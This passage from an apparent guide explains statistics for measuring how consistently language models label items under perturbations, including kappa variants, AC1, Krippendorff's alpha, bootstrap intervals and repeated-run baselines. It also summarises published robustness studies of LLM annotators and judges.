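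*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) used AC1 to measure agreement between language models that screened papers, because nearly all the decisions in some of its reviews were the same and a few mistakes would have made κ fall sharply. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments of which documents were relevant to a search. It used AC1 as its main measure because κ fell towards zero in groups of documents with very uneven labels, while AC1 continued to vary.

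The results in the table are a good test of this advice. When the model lost every flag, AC1 was 0.96, slightly higher than when 80% of the flags survived. This is the lowest value AC1 can take with those label shares, because the two runs disagree as much as they can. A model that picked 20 comments at random in each run would also score about 0.96. In Vach and Gerke's equivalent case, two raters each use one label 90% of the time and disagree as much as possible, which gives a κ of −0.11 but an AC1 of 0.76.

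AC1 is a poor replacement for κ when the rare label matters, because its formula assumes that a model rarely guesses when its label shares are uneven. A model can flag very few comments and still be inconsistent about which ones it flags.

Adding easy comments also raises AC1. Including the 9,000 birthday greetings would raise AC1 for the full-stop test from 0.95 to 0.996, while κ would rise only to 0.80.

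Many researchers describe AC1 values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for κ in 1977, which calls values above 0.80 "almost perfect". A model that reversed every removal decision would get that label. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the scale for AC1, which is usually larger than κ. They also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased, because Gwet measured bias against a true value that he defined within his own framework.

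Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different replacement, the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. It is the sum of the squared matching counts divided by the sum of the products of each label's two totals. For the full-stop test, B is (80² + 880²) / (100² + 900²) = 0.95. When every flag is lost, B is 0.96, so it has the same weakness as AC1. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider it an advantage that B and AC1 stay close to raw agreement when nearly all the matches involve one label, but a tester who started using κ because raw agreement was misleading has little reason to agree.

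Defenders of AC1 are right that κ can change a lot when a few rare items flip, but a more stable measure doesn't help if it is stable because it mostly ignores those items. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language processing, notes that some studies with extreme imbalance report AC1 alongside κ, which lets readers see the difference. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports both, along with raw agreement, when it compares two models' labels for research papers. For one set of papers whose labels were all the same by design, it omits κ as undefined and reports only AC1 and raw agreement. Testers should be careful with AC1 in such cases, because the program that keeps every comment has an AC1 of 1.

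### Agreement on each label

The paper-screening study also checked for mistakes on the rare label by counting the relevant papers that each model wrongly excluded. This count requires gold labels. Without them, the staff can measure agreement separately for each label, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested in 1990.

Agreement on flagged comments is twice the number of comments flagged in both runs, divided by the total number of flags in the two runs. For the full-stop test, this gives 160/200 = 0.80. If someone picks one of the 200 flags at random, there is an 80% chance that the other run flagged the same comment. The same calculation for unflagged comments gives 1,760/1,800 = 0.98. Each value equals the F1 score for that label when one run's predictions are used as the gold labels.

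When the model lost every flag, agreement was 0 on flagged comments and 0.98 on unflagged ones, so these two numbers show what went wrong. For the dogs' left eyes, Kowalska and colleagues report agreement of 94% for approvals but 22% for rejections, which is more useful to a breeder than either κ or PABAK.

Neither number is corrected for chance. If the model picked 100 comments at random in each run, agreement would be about 0.10 on flagged comments and 0.90 on unflagged ones. Correcting the observed values for this gives

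flagged: (0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.78

unflagged: (0.978 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.78

Both corrected values equal κ, as they do for any table with two labels. With more labels, the corrected values can differ. The uncorrected values are also useful in that case because they show which label is least stable. For the 200 paraphrased reviews, agreement was 0.88 on "negative", 0.83 on "positive" and 0.73 on "neutral".

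### Scott's pi and the Matthews correlation

Scott's π uses the same formula as κ but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two runs' label shares. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that κ allows two raters to have different probabilities of choosing a label, while π assumes they are the same.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient when the two labels are coded as 0 and 1. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a version for any number of labels that has the same numerator as κ but a different divisor. If p is a label's share in one run and q is its share in the other, the formula is

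Matthews correlation = (P_o − P_e) / √((1 − Σp²)(1 − Σq²))

κ, π and the Matthews correlation are equal if the share of each label doesn't change. Otherwise π is lower than κ, and the Matthews correlation is usually further from zero than κ. In the earlier example, where 400 of 1,000 reviews flip from positive to negative, π is 0.20, κ is 0.31 and the Matthews correlation is 0.43.

The three measures can differ widely on the same predictions. Qwen2-VL-7B answered "yes" far less often when an image came with an unrelated sentence, and the published figures imply a π of about 0.04, a κ of 0.20 and a Matthews correlation of 0.33.

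For robustness testing, the case for π is stronger than the case for κ. The perturbation caused the change in label shares, so there is little reason to adjust for it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) prefer κ for comparing different language models, because they don't want to assume that the models are equally accurate. They accept that π makes sense for measuring the reliability of a survey, which is closer to comparing two runs of one model.

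The Matthews correlation is the least suitable of the three. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that, when computed against gold labels, it gives higher scores to classifiers whose decisions are more uneven, even if they are no better. Opitz makes a similar criticism and finds κ easier to interpret. The difference between the two measures is often small. Among eight leading systems in a 2017 competition to classify the sentiment of tweets, it never exceeded 0.02. But the systems' scores were close together, and the one that ranked third by κ ranked fifth by the Matthews correlation.

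### Several perturbations at once

Fleiss' kappa gives a single score for any number of runs. Despite its name, it extends Scott's π, not Cohen's κ. For each comment, the tester calculates the share of pairs of runs that gave it the same label, then averages these shares to get the observed agreement. The tester calculates chance agreement from how often each label appears across all runs combined.

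In the earlier example, five sets of paraphrases each flip a different 40 comments. Including the original, there are six runs, which form 15 pairs. Predictions for the 800 comments that never flip match in all 15 pairs, and predictions for the other 200 match in 10. Observed agreement is therefore 0.933, chance agreement is 0.82, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.63.

The average κ between the original run and each paraphrased run was 0.78. Fleiss' kappa is lower because it also compares the paraphrased runs with each other, and any two of them differ on 80 comments. It measures how well the predictions for any two wordings agree, which is useful if users might write a comment in any of the six ways.

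Fleiss' kappa also works when an item can have several labels at once. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had language models mark patterns of distorted thinking in texts, and a text could contain more than one. It treated each of 11 patterns as a separate yes/no question, calculated Fleiss' kappa for each across five runs, and averaged the results.

Krippendorff's alpha, written α, is more flexible. Its formula is

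α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between labels given to the same item and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. For unordered labels, a pair counts as 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For ordered labels, the tester can make larger differences count more. In the example with six runs, α is also 0.63, because it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size.

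α's main practical advantage is that it can use items with missing labels. If a model labels a comment and four of its five paraphrases but refuses to label the fifth, the five labels still provide 10 pairs. With only two runs, a comment with a missing label has no pairs left, so α excludes it.

Barrie and colleagues measure prompt stability with α, treating each run as a rater. They recalculate α as they add runs, and also calculate it between each run and the one before, because a score for all runs combined can hide a sudden change.

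### Comparing probabilities

All the measures so far use only the predicted labels, so they can miss large changes in a model's confidence. Suppose deleting a full stop lowers the probability of "remove" from 0.99 to 0.51 for one comment and raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 for another. Only the second comment's label changes, even though its probability changes much less. Goel and colleagues use similar numbers to argue for comparing probabilities.

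If the model provides its probabilities, the tester can multiply the two runs' probabilities for each label and add the products. The sum is the chance that two labels, one drawn at random from each run's prediction, would match. Averaging this chance over all items gives an observed agreement that needs no gold labels. Goel and colleagues define probabilistic versions of κ and π, which calculate chance agreement from each label's average probability.

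Goel and colleagues give an example with two items and two labels. The first model gives the first label a probability of 0.9 on one item and 0.8 on the other, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Observed agreement is 0.61, chance agreement is 0.605, and probabilistic κ is 0.01. Both models choose the first label for both items, so ordinary κ is undefined. The paper lists it as 0.00, although its figures give 0/0.

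This approach has a serious drawback for robustness testing, because it gives uncertain models a lower score even when their predictions are perfectly stable. If a model gives "remove" a probability of 0.6 both before and after a perturbation, the observed agreement for that comment is only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem. It compares each of the two probability distributions with their average, and it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. It is 0.27 for the change from 0.99 to 0.51 but only 0.0003 for the change from 0.49 to 0.51. It can therefore reveal a perturbation that lowers the model's confidence in many predictions without changing the predicted labels.

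Average divergence doesn't correct for chance, so it has the same problem with rare labels as the flip rate. If 20 confident flags disappear, 20 equally confident ones appear on other comments and no other probabilities change, the average over 1,000 comments is only about 0.04. The staff would do better to report it alongside κ and to look separately at the comments that either run flagged.

### Measures that require gold labels

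Some measures with similar formulas need the correct answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency*. They wanted to know whether image classifiers and people find the same images difficult. They marked each answer right or wrong and calculated κ from those marks. Observed agreement is then the share of items that both got right or both got wrong, and expected agreement comes from their accuracies:

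expected agreement = accuracy₁ × accuracy₂ + (1 − accuracy₁) × (1 − accuracy₂)

Error consistency can differ greatly from κ on the same paired predictions. Models A and B both had a κ of 0.78, but error consistency is 0.58 for A, which was 95% accurate, and 0.92 for B, which was 60% accurate. B scores higher because two runs at 60% accuracy would match less often by chance than two at 95%.

With three or more labels, error consistency also misses flips from one wrong label to another. If all 36 flips in the review test were of this kind, error consistency would be 1, while κ would still be 0.73.

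Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to count such flips and to use probabilities. They apply it mostly to multiple-choice questions. Its observed agreement is the average product of probabilities described above. CAPA requires gold labels only for expected agreement, which uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. It assumes that two unrelated models would spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

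CAPA therefore needs gold labels for only one average per run. The staff could estimate both averages from a labelled sample and calculate observed agreement on all the comments, but it isn't clear that they should. Goel and colleagues correct for accuracy because two good models will often agree by being right, which is little evidence of whether they make the same mistakes. In a robustness test, however, the tester wants the model to be right both times.

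They also object to using κ for multiple-choice questions because the option letters have no fixed meaning, so a model's share of "B" answers depends on where the test writers put the correct options. The objection doesn't apply to labels such as "remove" and "keep", which mean the same thing for every comment.

Cohen's h, another measure from Jacob Cohen, compares two proportions. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models in Non-adversarial Scenarios*, apply it to accuracy before and after a perturbation:

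h = 2 arcsin √(accuracy after) − 2 arcsin √(accuracy before)

Some researchers prefer Cohen's h to the performance drop rate, which divides the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 0.875, but the reverse change has a rate of −7. Cohen's h is −1.57 for the fall and 1.57 for the rise. It also gives more weight to changes near 0 or 1. A fall of four percentage points gives an h of −0.16 when accuracy starts at 95%, but only −0.08 when it starts at 60%.

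Because h compares overall accuracies, it can be 0 even when many predictions have flipped. Ackerman and colleagues therefore calculate it for each question and its variants, then average both the signed and the absolute values. For the older model Mixtral-Instruct on a set of factual questions, the signed average was −0.04 and the absolute average was 0.16, after they divided h by π to put it on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the model's answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and most of these changes cancelled out in the signed average.

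The formula for h works for any two proportions, so the staff can also use it without gold labels to compare the shares of comments flagged before and after a perturbation. If the share falls from 10% to 6%, h is −0.15. h measures the same kind of one-way shift that McNemar's test detects. It can't replace κ, because it would be 0 if the model flagged 100 comments before the perturbation and 100 entirely different ones after it.

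## Sampling error and the baseline of repeated runs

The κ of 0.78 for the full-stop test comes from 1,000 comments. With a different 1,000 from the same site, the model might have flipped 33 labels or 47, and κ would have been 0.82 or 0.74. The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is roughly the typical distance between κ in a sample and the value that all the site's comments would give. A simple formula for n items is

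standard error = √(P_o(1 − P_o) / n) / (1 − P_e)

For the full-stop test, the standard error of kappa is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000) / 0.18 = 0.034. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.85.

Cohen proposed this formula in 1960. It treats P_e as a fixed number, although the staff estimate it from the same predictions as P_o. Geirhos and colleagues point out that later work showed the resulting interval to be wrong, and that influential publications still use it. For the full-stop test, the corrected formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, gives the same result as the simple one, 0.034. The simple formula is less accurate when agreement is poor. If the second run had picked its 100 flags at random, the simple formula would give 0.067, more than twice the correct 0.032.

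### Why rare labels make κ less certain

The simple formula can also be written in terms of flips:

standard error = √((1 − κ) × P_o / flips expected by chance)

The precision of κ therefore depends mostly on how many flips chance would produce, and this number is small when one label is rare. The table keeps κ at 0.78 and the sample at 1,000 comments:

| Share flagged in both runs | Flips expected by chance | Standard error | 95% interval |
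|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.020 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| 10% | 180 | 0.034 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| 5% | 95 | 0.048 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| 2% | 39 | 0.075 | 0.63 to 0.92 |

A site where the model flags 2% of comments would need about 4,700 comments to match the precision that 1,000 comments give at a site where it flags 10%.

These intervals can also include impossible values. For the right eyes of 58 dogs, Kowalska and colleagues report a κ of 0.91 with an interval from 0.66 to 1.17, and they warn readers to ignore the part above 1. When the model lost all 20 of its flags, the simple formula gives an interval from about −0.33 to 0.29, but κ can't fall below about −0.02 with those label shares.

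### The bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids these formulas by imitating the collection of new samples. The staff list the 1,000 comments, each with its original and perturbed prediction. They draw 1,000 comments from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Then they compute κ, including a new P_e, for the comments they drew. After repeating this a few thousand times, they discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the κ values. The remaining range is the 95% interval, and it can't extend past 1.

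The two predictions for a comment have to stay together, just as they did when the staff matched the lists by ID.

Each comment may also have several perturbed versions. With five paraphrases of each comment, the staff have 5,000 pairs of predictions but still only 1,000 comments, and a borderline comment may flip under several of the paraphrases. They should therefore resample the original comments, keeping all the predictions for each comment together. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, do this when they test language models that judge whether AI agents behaved safely, and explain that drawing each rewritten version separately would make the intervals too narrow. In the worst case, where all five paraphrases flip the same comments, treating the 5,000 pairs as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.034 to 0.015 without adding any information.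 If comments resemble each other because they come from the same thread, the staff should resample whole threads.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model also flags 100 comments in each run but flips its label on 54 comments between runs, for a κ of 0.70. Its interval, 0.62 to 0.78, overlaps the first model's. This overlap doesn't settle whether the first model is more stable, because both were tested on the same comments.

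A better method is to resample comments with all four predictions attached, then compute both values of κ and their difference for each resample. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use joint resampling in *Compared to What?* to compare two ways of changing a prompt. They note that resampling the two conditions separately would inflate the variance of the difference.

Joint resampling narrows the interval more when the models flip on more of the same comments. If 35 comments flip in both models, the difference of 0.08 has an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.13, so the first model is probably more stable. If only 15 flip in both, the interval is about −0.01 to 0.16, and it is unclear which model is more stable. The second case may be more realistic, because Weng and colleagues found that for any two of their models, less than 20% of the items that flipped in either model flipped in both.

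Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to a published ranking of 52 image classifiers by how closely their errors matched people's. Every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours', and the researchers concluded that the differences between models were unresolved. That is probably right for neighbours in the ranking, but overlap alone doesn't prove it, since the models classified the same images.

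### How many items to test

Klein and colleagues also simulated pairs of classifiers whose true κ was 0.5. Even with 400 items, the intervals were about 0.2 wide, and they were wider when the classifiers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In small samples at these extremes, the bootstrapped values also tended to be too low, because κ is 0 in any resample where one classifier happens to be right on every item.

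Both findings come from κ computed on whether each answer was right or wrong, but they also hold for predicted labels if the share of the most common label replaces accuracy. Suppose the staff test only 100 comments and each run flags two. About 13% of resamples will contain none of the comments flagged in the original run, so κ will be 0 or undefined. Reporting how many resamples gave an undefined κ is useful, because dropping them without comment hides how little can be concluded from the sample. With 1,000 comments and 20 flags, a resample almost never misses all the flagged comments.

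Other parts of their advice must be adapted for κ between predictions. They recommend tasks on which accuracy is about 75% and no higher than 90%, but here even 99% accuracy is not a problem as long as the model uses its labels fairly evenly. Their rule of thumb of at least 1,000 items is reasonable at that level of balance, but the table above shows that the interval is still wide when the model flags only 2%. Their significance test, of whether κ differs from 0, is of little use for two runs of one model because nobody expects the runs to be unrelated.

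Their simulation can also help the staff choose a sample size before running anything. It uses the copy model, in which the second run carries over some labels and redraws the rest:

1. Choose a plausible κ, the label shares and a number of comments.
2. Draw an original label for each comment according to the label shares.
3. Carry each label over with probability κ, and otherwise draw a new one from the same shares.
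4. Compute κ from the two lists.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times and see how wide the middle 95% of the values is.

If the range is too wide, the staff try a larger number. Klein and colleagues carry over a fixed number of labels in step 3, which leaves out some of the variation and makes the range slightly too narrow. The copy model is probably wrong about which comments flip, but this doesn't matter here because, if the comments are a random sample, the uncertainty depends only on how often each combination of labels occurs.

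The simple formula also works for a quick answer. To estimate a κ of 0.78 to within ±0.05, the staff need about 600 comments if the model flags half of them, 1,800 if it flags 10%, and 8,600 if it flags 2%.

### Why identical inputs can get different labels

Using more comments makes the estimate of κ more precise, but it doesn't show whether the perturbation caused the flips, because a language model can change its answer even when the input stays the same.

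Repeated runs differ partly by design. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Testers can't always set it to zero. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the user changes the temperature from its default.

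Even at temperature zero, the computed probabilities can vary slightly. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes the company Thinking Machines Lab's explanation of why the order changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size affects how the server groups the additions. The same batch would always give the same result, but a user can't control who else is sending requests. The lab calls this varying load the main reason that nearly all hosted language models give inconsistent results (quoted in Willison, 2025).

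Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. In all 62 cases, the top two tokens were nearly tied. When they ran each text alone twice, nothing changed.

A rate of 0.19% would hardly matter for a model that answers with a single token. But a model that reasons before it answers may write hundreds of tokens, and one early change can change the rest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out solutions to school mathematics problems. Without training to avoid near-ties, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. A different solution can still reach the same answer, so the share of changed answers may be much lower.

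### Measuring the baseline

The staff can run the model twice on the original comments to find out how many flips happen even when the text is unchanged. The agreement between these two runs is the repeated-run baseline. Suppose 20 comments flip, ten in each direction, and the model flags 100 each time. The baseline κ is 1 − 20/180 = 0.89, compared with 0.78 after deleting the full stops. If the baseline had also been 0.78, the test would have given no evidence that the missing full stops affected the model.

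Both values have sampling error, so the staff should resample comments, keeping each comment's three predictions together, and calculate the difference between the two values in each resample. If ten comments flipped in both comparisons, the difference of 0.11 would have an interval of about 0.04 to 0.18. Weng and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 185 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a flip rate five percentage points above a baseline of 5%, and about 477 items to detect one three points above it. These numbers are only starting points because the calculation treats the baseline as known exactly.

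The baseline runs should resemble the perturbed run in everything except the perturbation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching did not change their model's scores on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens, batches of eight changed the scores at more than half of the positions. A baseline measured on short comments may therefore be wrong for long ones. Interleaving the baseline and perturbed runs also helps, because otherwise a busy server or a model update could look like an effect of the perturbation. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) interleaved its runs, repeating each of 50 prompts 30 times within one day and alternating between model settings. But it measured this baseline separately from its paraphrase test, and a separate set of prompts may contain more or fewer borderline cases.

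With several runs of each version, the staff can also use a permutation test. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to each original prompt and ten to its altered version. If the alteration had no effect, the 20 answers would be interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them between the two sets 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled sets differed at least as much as the real ones. Prompts that got the same answer all 20 times were uninformative, which left only 7 to 80 of the 100 prompts, depending on the task and the change.

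### Why subtraction is only approximate

Weng and colleagues measure the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate after a change in wording minus the flip rate between identical runs. They use it instead of κ because κ does not correct for this baseline. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, changed 6.8% of its verdicts between identical runs, and rewording the safety policy added only 1.1 percentage points.

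But the excess isn't the share of items that the perturbation affected. Suppose the model flags a comment with probability a before the perturbation and b after it. Two original runs differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and an original and a perturbed run differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The excess is therefore

(b − a) × (1 − 2a)

If the model flags a comment half the time, a is 0.5 and the excess is zero whatever b is, even if the perturbation makes the model flag the comment every time. If a is 0.6 and b is 1, the flip rate falls from 48% to 40%, so the excess is negative despite a large effect. Weng and colleagues got a slightly negative excess, −0.8 points, for GPT-5.6-sol. Chance could explain a value that small, but so could a perturbation that makes the model more decisive.

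The staff can fix this by also running the perturbed comments twice. If they subtract the average of the two repeated-run flip rates, the expected excess for each comment is (b − a)², which is zero only if the probability didn't change.

Subtracting one κ from another has the same weakness and a second one, because the perturbation may change the label shares and therefore P_e. Dividing is also defensible. If random variation and the perturbation each caused the model to redraw some labels independently, their κ values would multiply, and the perturbation's own κ would be 0.78/0.89 = 0.88. Subtracting the loss of 0.11 from 1 gives a similar result, 0.89, but the gap between the two methods grows as the baseline falls. It's best to report both measured values of κ and treat the difference as a rough guide.

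### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Many papers describe κ in words using Landis and Koch's scale. Its top band is "almost perfect", followed by "substantial" (above 0.60), "moderate" (above 0.40), "fair" (above 0.20) and "slight". Landis and Koch introduced the bands in discussing neurologists' agreement on diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

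Other scales set the boundaries between bands at different values. Kowalska and colleagues note that the κ of 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes is "slight" on this scale but "poor" on two others. Its interval runs from −0.02 to 0.38, so the true value could fall in any of several bands. Even with 1,000 comments, the interval for the full-stop test includes both "substantial" and "almost perfect" values.

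The bands are even less suitable for a model compared with itself. Two neurologists differ in training and experience, and getting them to a κ of 0.78 may take a lot of work, whereas two runs of one model differ only in the perturbation and any randomness the software adds. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, the baseline is 1, so deleting a full stop caused all 40 flips behind the "substantial" κ of 0.78.

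*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* applies the bands to five runs of a model on identical texts. It calls the agreement "moderate to substantial" and takes this as evidence that repeated runs can reveal reliable labels. But nothing changed between the runs, and a κ of 0.5, in the middle of the "moderate" band, would mean that the model's labels still differed between runs half as often as if the runs had been unrelated.

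The repeated-run baseline is a better standard for judging a perturbed κ, because it shows the κ that the same model gets when nothing has changed. Whether that level is good enough depends on how much harm a flip does. A site that removes threats might decide before the test how many flags it can accept losing, and 20 out of 100 could be too many whatever the band is called.

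## What studies of perturbed predictions have found

Most researchers who have compared a model's predictions before and after a perturbation had gold labels. Like Weber and colleagues, they measured agreement to learn something that accuracy couldn't show. κ alone would be an obvious choice for a benchmark with hidden test answers, but published examples are hard to find, and the studies below include none.

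### Files that nobody had labelled

The nearest case comes from ModelDB, an online collection of computer simulations of nerve cells. Many of its files simulate an ion channel or a receptor, but ModelDB records the types for each study, not for each file. In *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, Cohen, Yu and McDougal (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a smaller GPT model to choose one of 19 types for each of 5,133 files. (Inessa Cohen is not related to the kappa statistic, which Jacob Cohen introduced.) They had labelled only 1,100 of the files by hand, so agreement was their only measure for the other 4,033.

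Running GPT-5.2 again with the same prompt changed 4.6% of the labels, giving a Cohen's κ of 0.95. Adding short labelling guidelines to a prompt that contained only the file and the list of types changed 8–9% of the labels. The repeated-run figures imply that two unrelated sets of labels would disagree on about 92% of the files, so κ between the two prompts was roughly 0.9.

Adding guidelines gives the model new information, so it isn't purely a perturbation. On 253 labelled test files, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.1% with the guidelines, a gain of about five files. Some of the changed predictions were therefore corrections.

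Despite the κ of 0.95, about one label in eight was wrong. Of the test files, 49 were misclassified by at least one combination of model and prompt, and 22 were misclassified by every combination, so a majority vote couldn't have corrected them.

The annotators had recorded how confident they were in each label. GPT-5.2's repeated runs agreed about equally often on the files the annotators were sure of (95.3%) and on the others (94.4%). But when Cohen and colleagues added the guidelines to the smaller model's prompt, 9% of the labels on high-confidence files changed, compared with 18% on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the two results come from different models, but it suggests that changing the prompt mostly affects files that people also find hard to classify.

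Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar pattern with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had 13 models and three PhD students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies using the same instructions, and chose not to treat the human labels as correct. The models disagreed more on texts that the students also disagreed on. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the students and between the students and the models.

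These studies mainly compare different annotators, not two runs of one model, so they don't measure robustness directly. But they suggest that flips on unlabelled data could help identify unclear rules. For example, if typos keep changing the moderation model's decision on jokes about violence, the site's rule on such jokes may be unclear, and the staff could clarify it without changing the model.

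### Prompt design in older models

The ICL Consistency Test, which Weber and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example of using κ to measure a language model's robustness. "ICL" stands for in-context learning, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples. The test covers seven choices in writing such a prompt, such as how many examples to include and how to word the instruction. Each choice has two settings, which would give 128 combinations, but there are only 96, presumably because examples can't have balanced labels and also all have the same label.

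Weber and colleagues gave 600 questions in all 96 forms to four sizes of LLaMA, an early open-weight model, and four versions of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA. Across all models and choices, the highest Cohen's κ between a choice's two settings was 0.75. Larger Alpaca models were more consistent than smaller ones, but larger LLaMA models were not.

The questions had gold labels, and accuracy ranged from below chance to 67% depending on the prompt. Weber and colleagues had imagined a case in which equally accurate prompts lead to correct answers on different items, and with the labels they found a real case much like it. When they tried 15 wordings of the instruction, two groups of wordings both produced high accuracy but very different predictions.

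Some low values of κ aren't evidence of poor robustness. *Mind the instructions*, a companion paper by the same researchers, separates the choices that should affect a model's predictions from those that shouldn't. Three of the seven choices in the ICL Consistency Test are in the first group: the number of examples, whether their labels are balanced, and whether the instruction is good or bad. A model that learns from examples should change some of its answers when it is given five instead of two. The researchers also picked the good and bad instructions for their difference in accuracy, which guarantees some changed predictions. The test's overall score includes all seven choices, so it penalizes models for some changes that may be desirable.

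The companion paper adds model size, instruction tuning and a method for adjusting the output probabilities, for a total of 1,536 combinations. It uses the rule described earlier, which keeps only questions the model got right under at least one setting. With three possible answers, the rule also drops questions on which the model only switched between the two wrong answers.

Keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly at least once makes κ depend on accuracy in a new way. A model that answers 600 questions twice, guessing at random among three equally common answers, will be right both times on about 67 questions and right exactly once on about 267. Only the 67 count as matches among these 334 questions, so raw agreement is 20%, while chance agreement is still 33%. κ is therefore −0.2, although it would be about 0 on all 600 questions. Some of the models were close to guessing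 under some prompts, so the restriction may have exaggerated the advantage of the better ones.

Even so, the main results are plausible. κ was higher for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones. It was very low when the solved examples came from a different task, and low between two instructions chosen for their similar accuracy.

### Rewording the instructions

Barrie and colleagues separated the effect of rewording a prompt from the variation between identical runs. For each of their twelve annotation tasks, they first gave GPT-3.5 the same prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. The average Krippendorff's α was above 0.8 for most tasks.

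The researchers then had a paraphrasing program rewrite each prompt ten times at each of 25 temperatures. Higher temperatures produced paraphrases further from the original, and α generally fell as the temperature rose. Some of the high-temperature prompts were garbled, so a low α there is weak evidence about robustness. More worryingly, α fell quickly on some tasks even at low temperatures. The researchers inspected prompts that scored below 0.8 and found that many had kept their original meaning.

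In one of the least stable tasks, GPT-3.5 guessed whether an American had voted for Biden or Trump from a short profile with party and ideology removed. The researchers repeated the four least stable tasks with a newer OpenAI model, which was more stable overall but about as unstable on this one. The profile probably didn't contain enough information for a stable answer.

In another task, some of the apparent instability came from the format of the replies. GPT-3.5 was supposed to give the topic of a survey answer as a number, but it sometimes wrote a sentence naming the topic instead. α was much higher after the researchers removed these replies. Some of the tasks had gold labels, such as the party of each senator whose tweets the model classified.

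Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, measured raw agreement rather than kappa. Liu wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational, and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. In one task, the models sorted 500 questions by type of answer, such as a number or a place. In the other, they rated the truthfulness of 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale.

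On the question-sorting task, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts about 71% of the time on average. With six labels, this corresponds to a κ of about 0.65 if the model used them equally often, and less if it used some more often than others. The task had gold labels, and the model's accuracy against them ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt.

Exact agreement between pairs of prompts on the truthfulness ratings ranged from 46% to 71%, so even the best pair agreed no more often than the average pair on the other task. Liu concludes that the truthfulness ratings were more stable, because agreement varied less from pair to pair. But a small spread means only that the pairs had similar levels of agreement, even if those levels were low.

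Liu also scored the ratings with partial credit for near misses, as weighted κ does, but without subtracting chance agreement. Two unrelated sets of ratings that each used all six steps equally often would still average 0.61. High scores on this measure are therefore weak evidence that the model's ratings don't depend on the wording.

On the question-sorting task, when Liu took a majority vote across ten prompts at a time, average agreement between the votes rose to 95% for GPT-4o mini. Some of this increase may come from overlap between the groups, because two groups of ten drawn at random from the 20 prompts would share five on average.

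### How far agreement fell in Prompt Lottery

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied language models that score other models' responses. They combined 33 pairs of datasets and scoring tasks with five models and five wordings of each prompt, for 825 conditions. One wording was the original, and Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, wrote the other four.

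They also measured a baseline by running each model five times on the same 100 items with the same prompt and a temperature close to zero. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of runs was 0.86, and Fleiss' kappa for all five runs was 0.89. With the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.39.

Subasic and colleagues write that rewording the prompt lowered Fleiss' kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, but their results table shows a smaller fall, to an average of 0.40 across models and eight scoring tasks. The lowest average for any task is 0.26, so no weighting of the tasks could give an overall average of 0.24.

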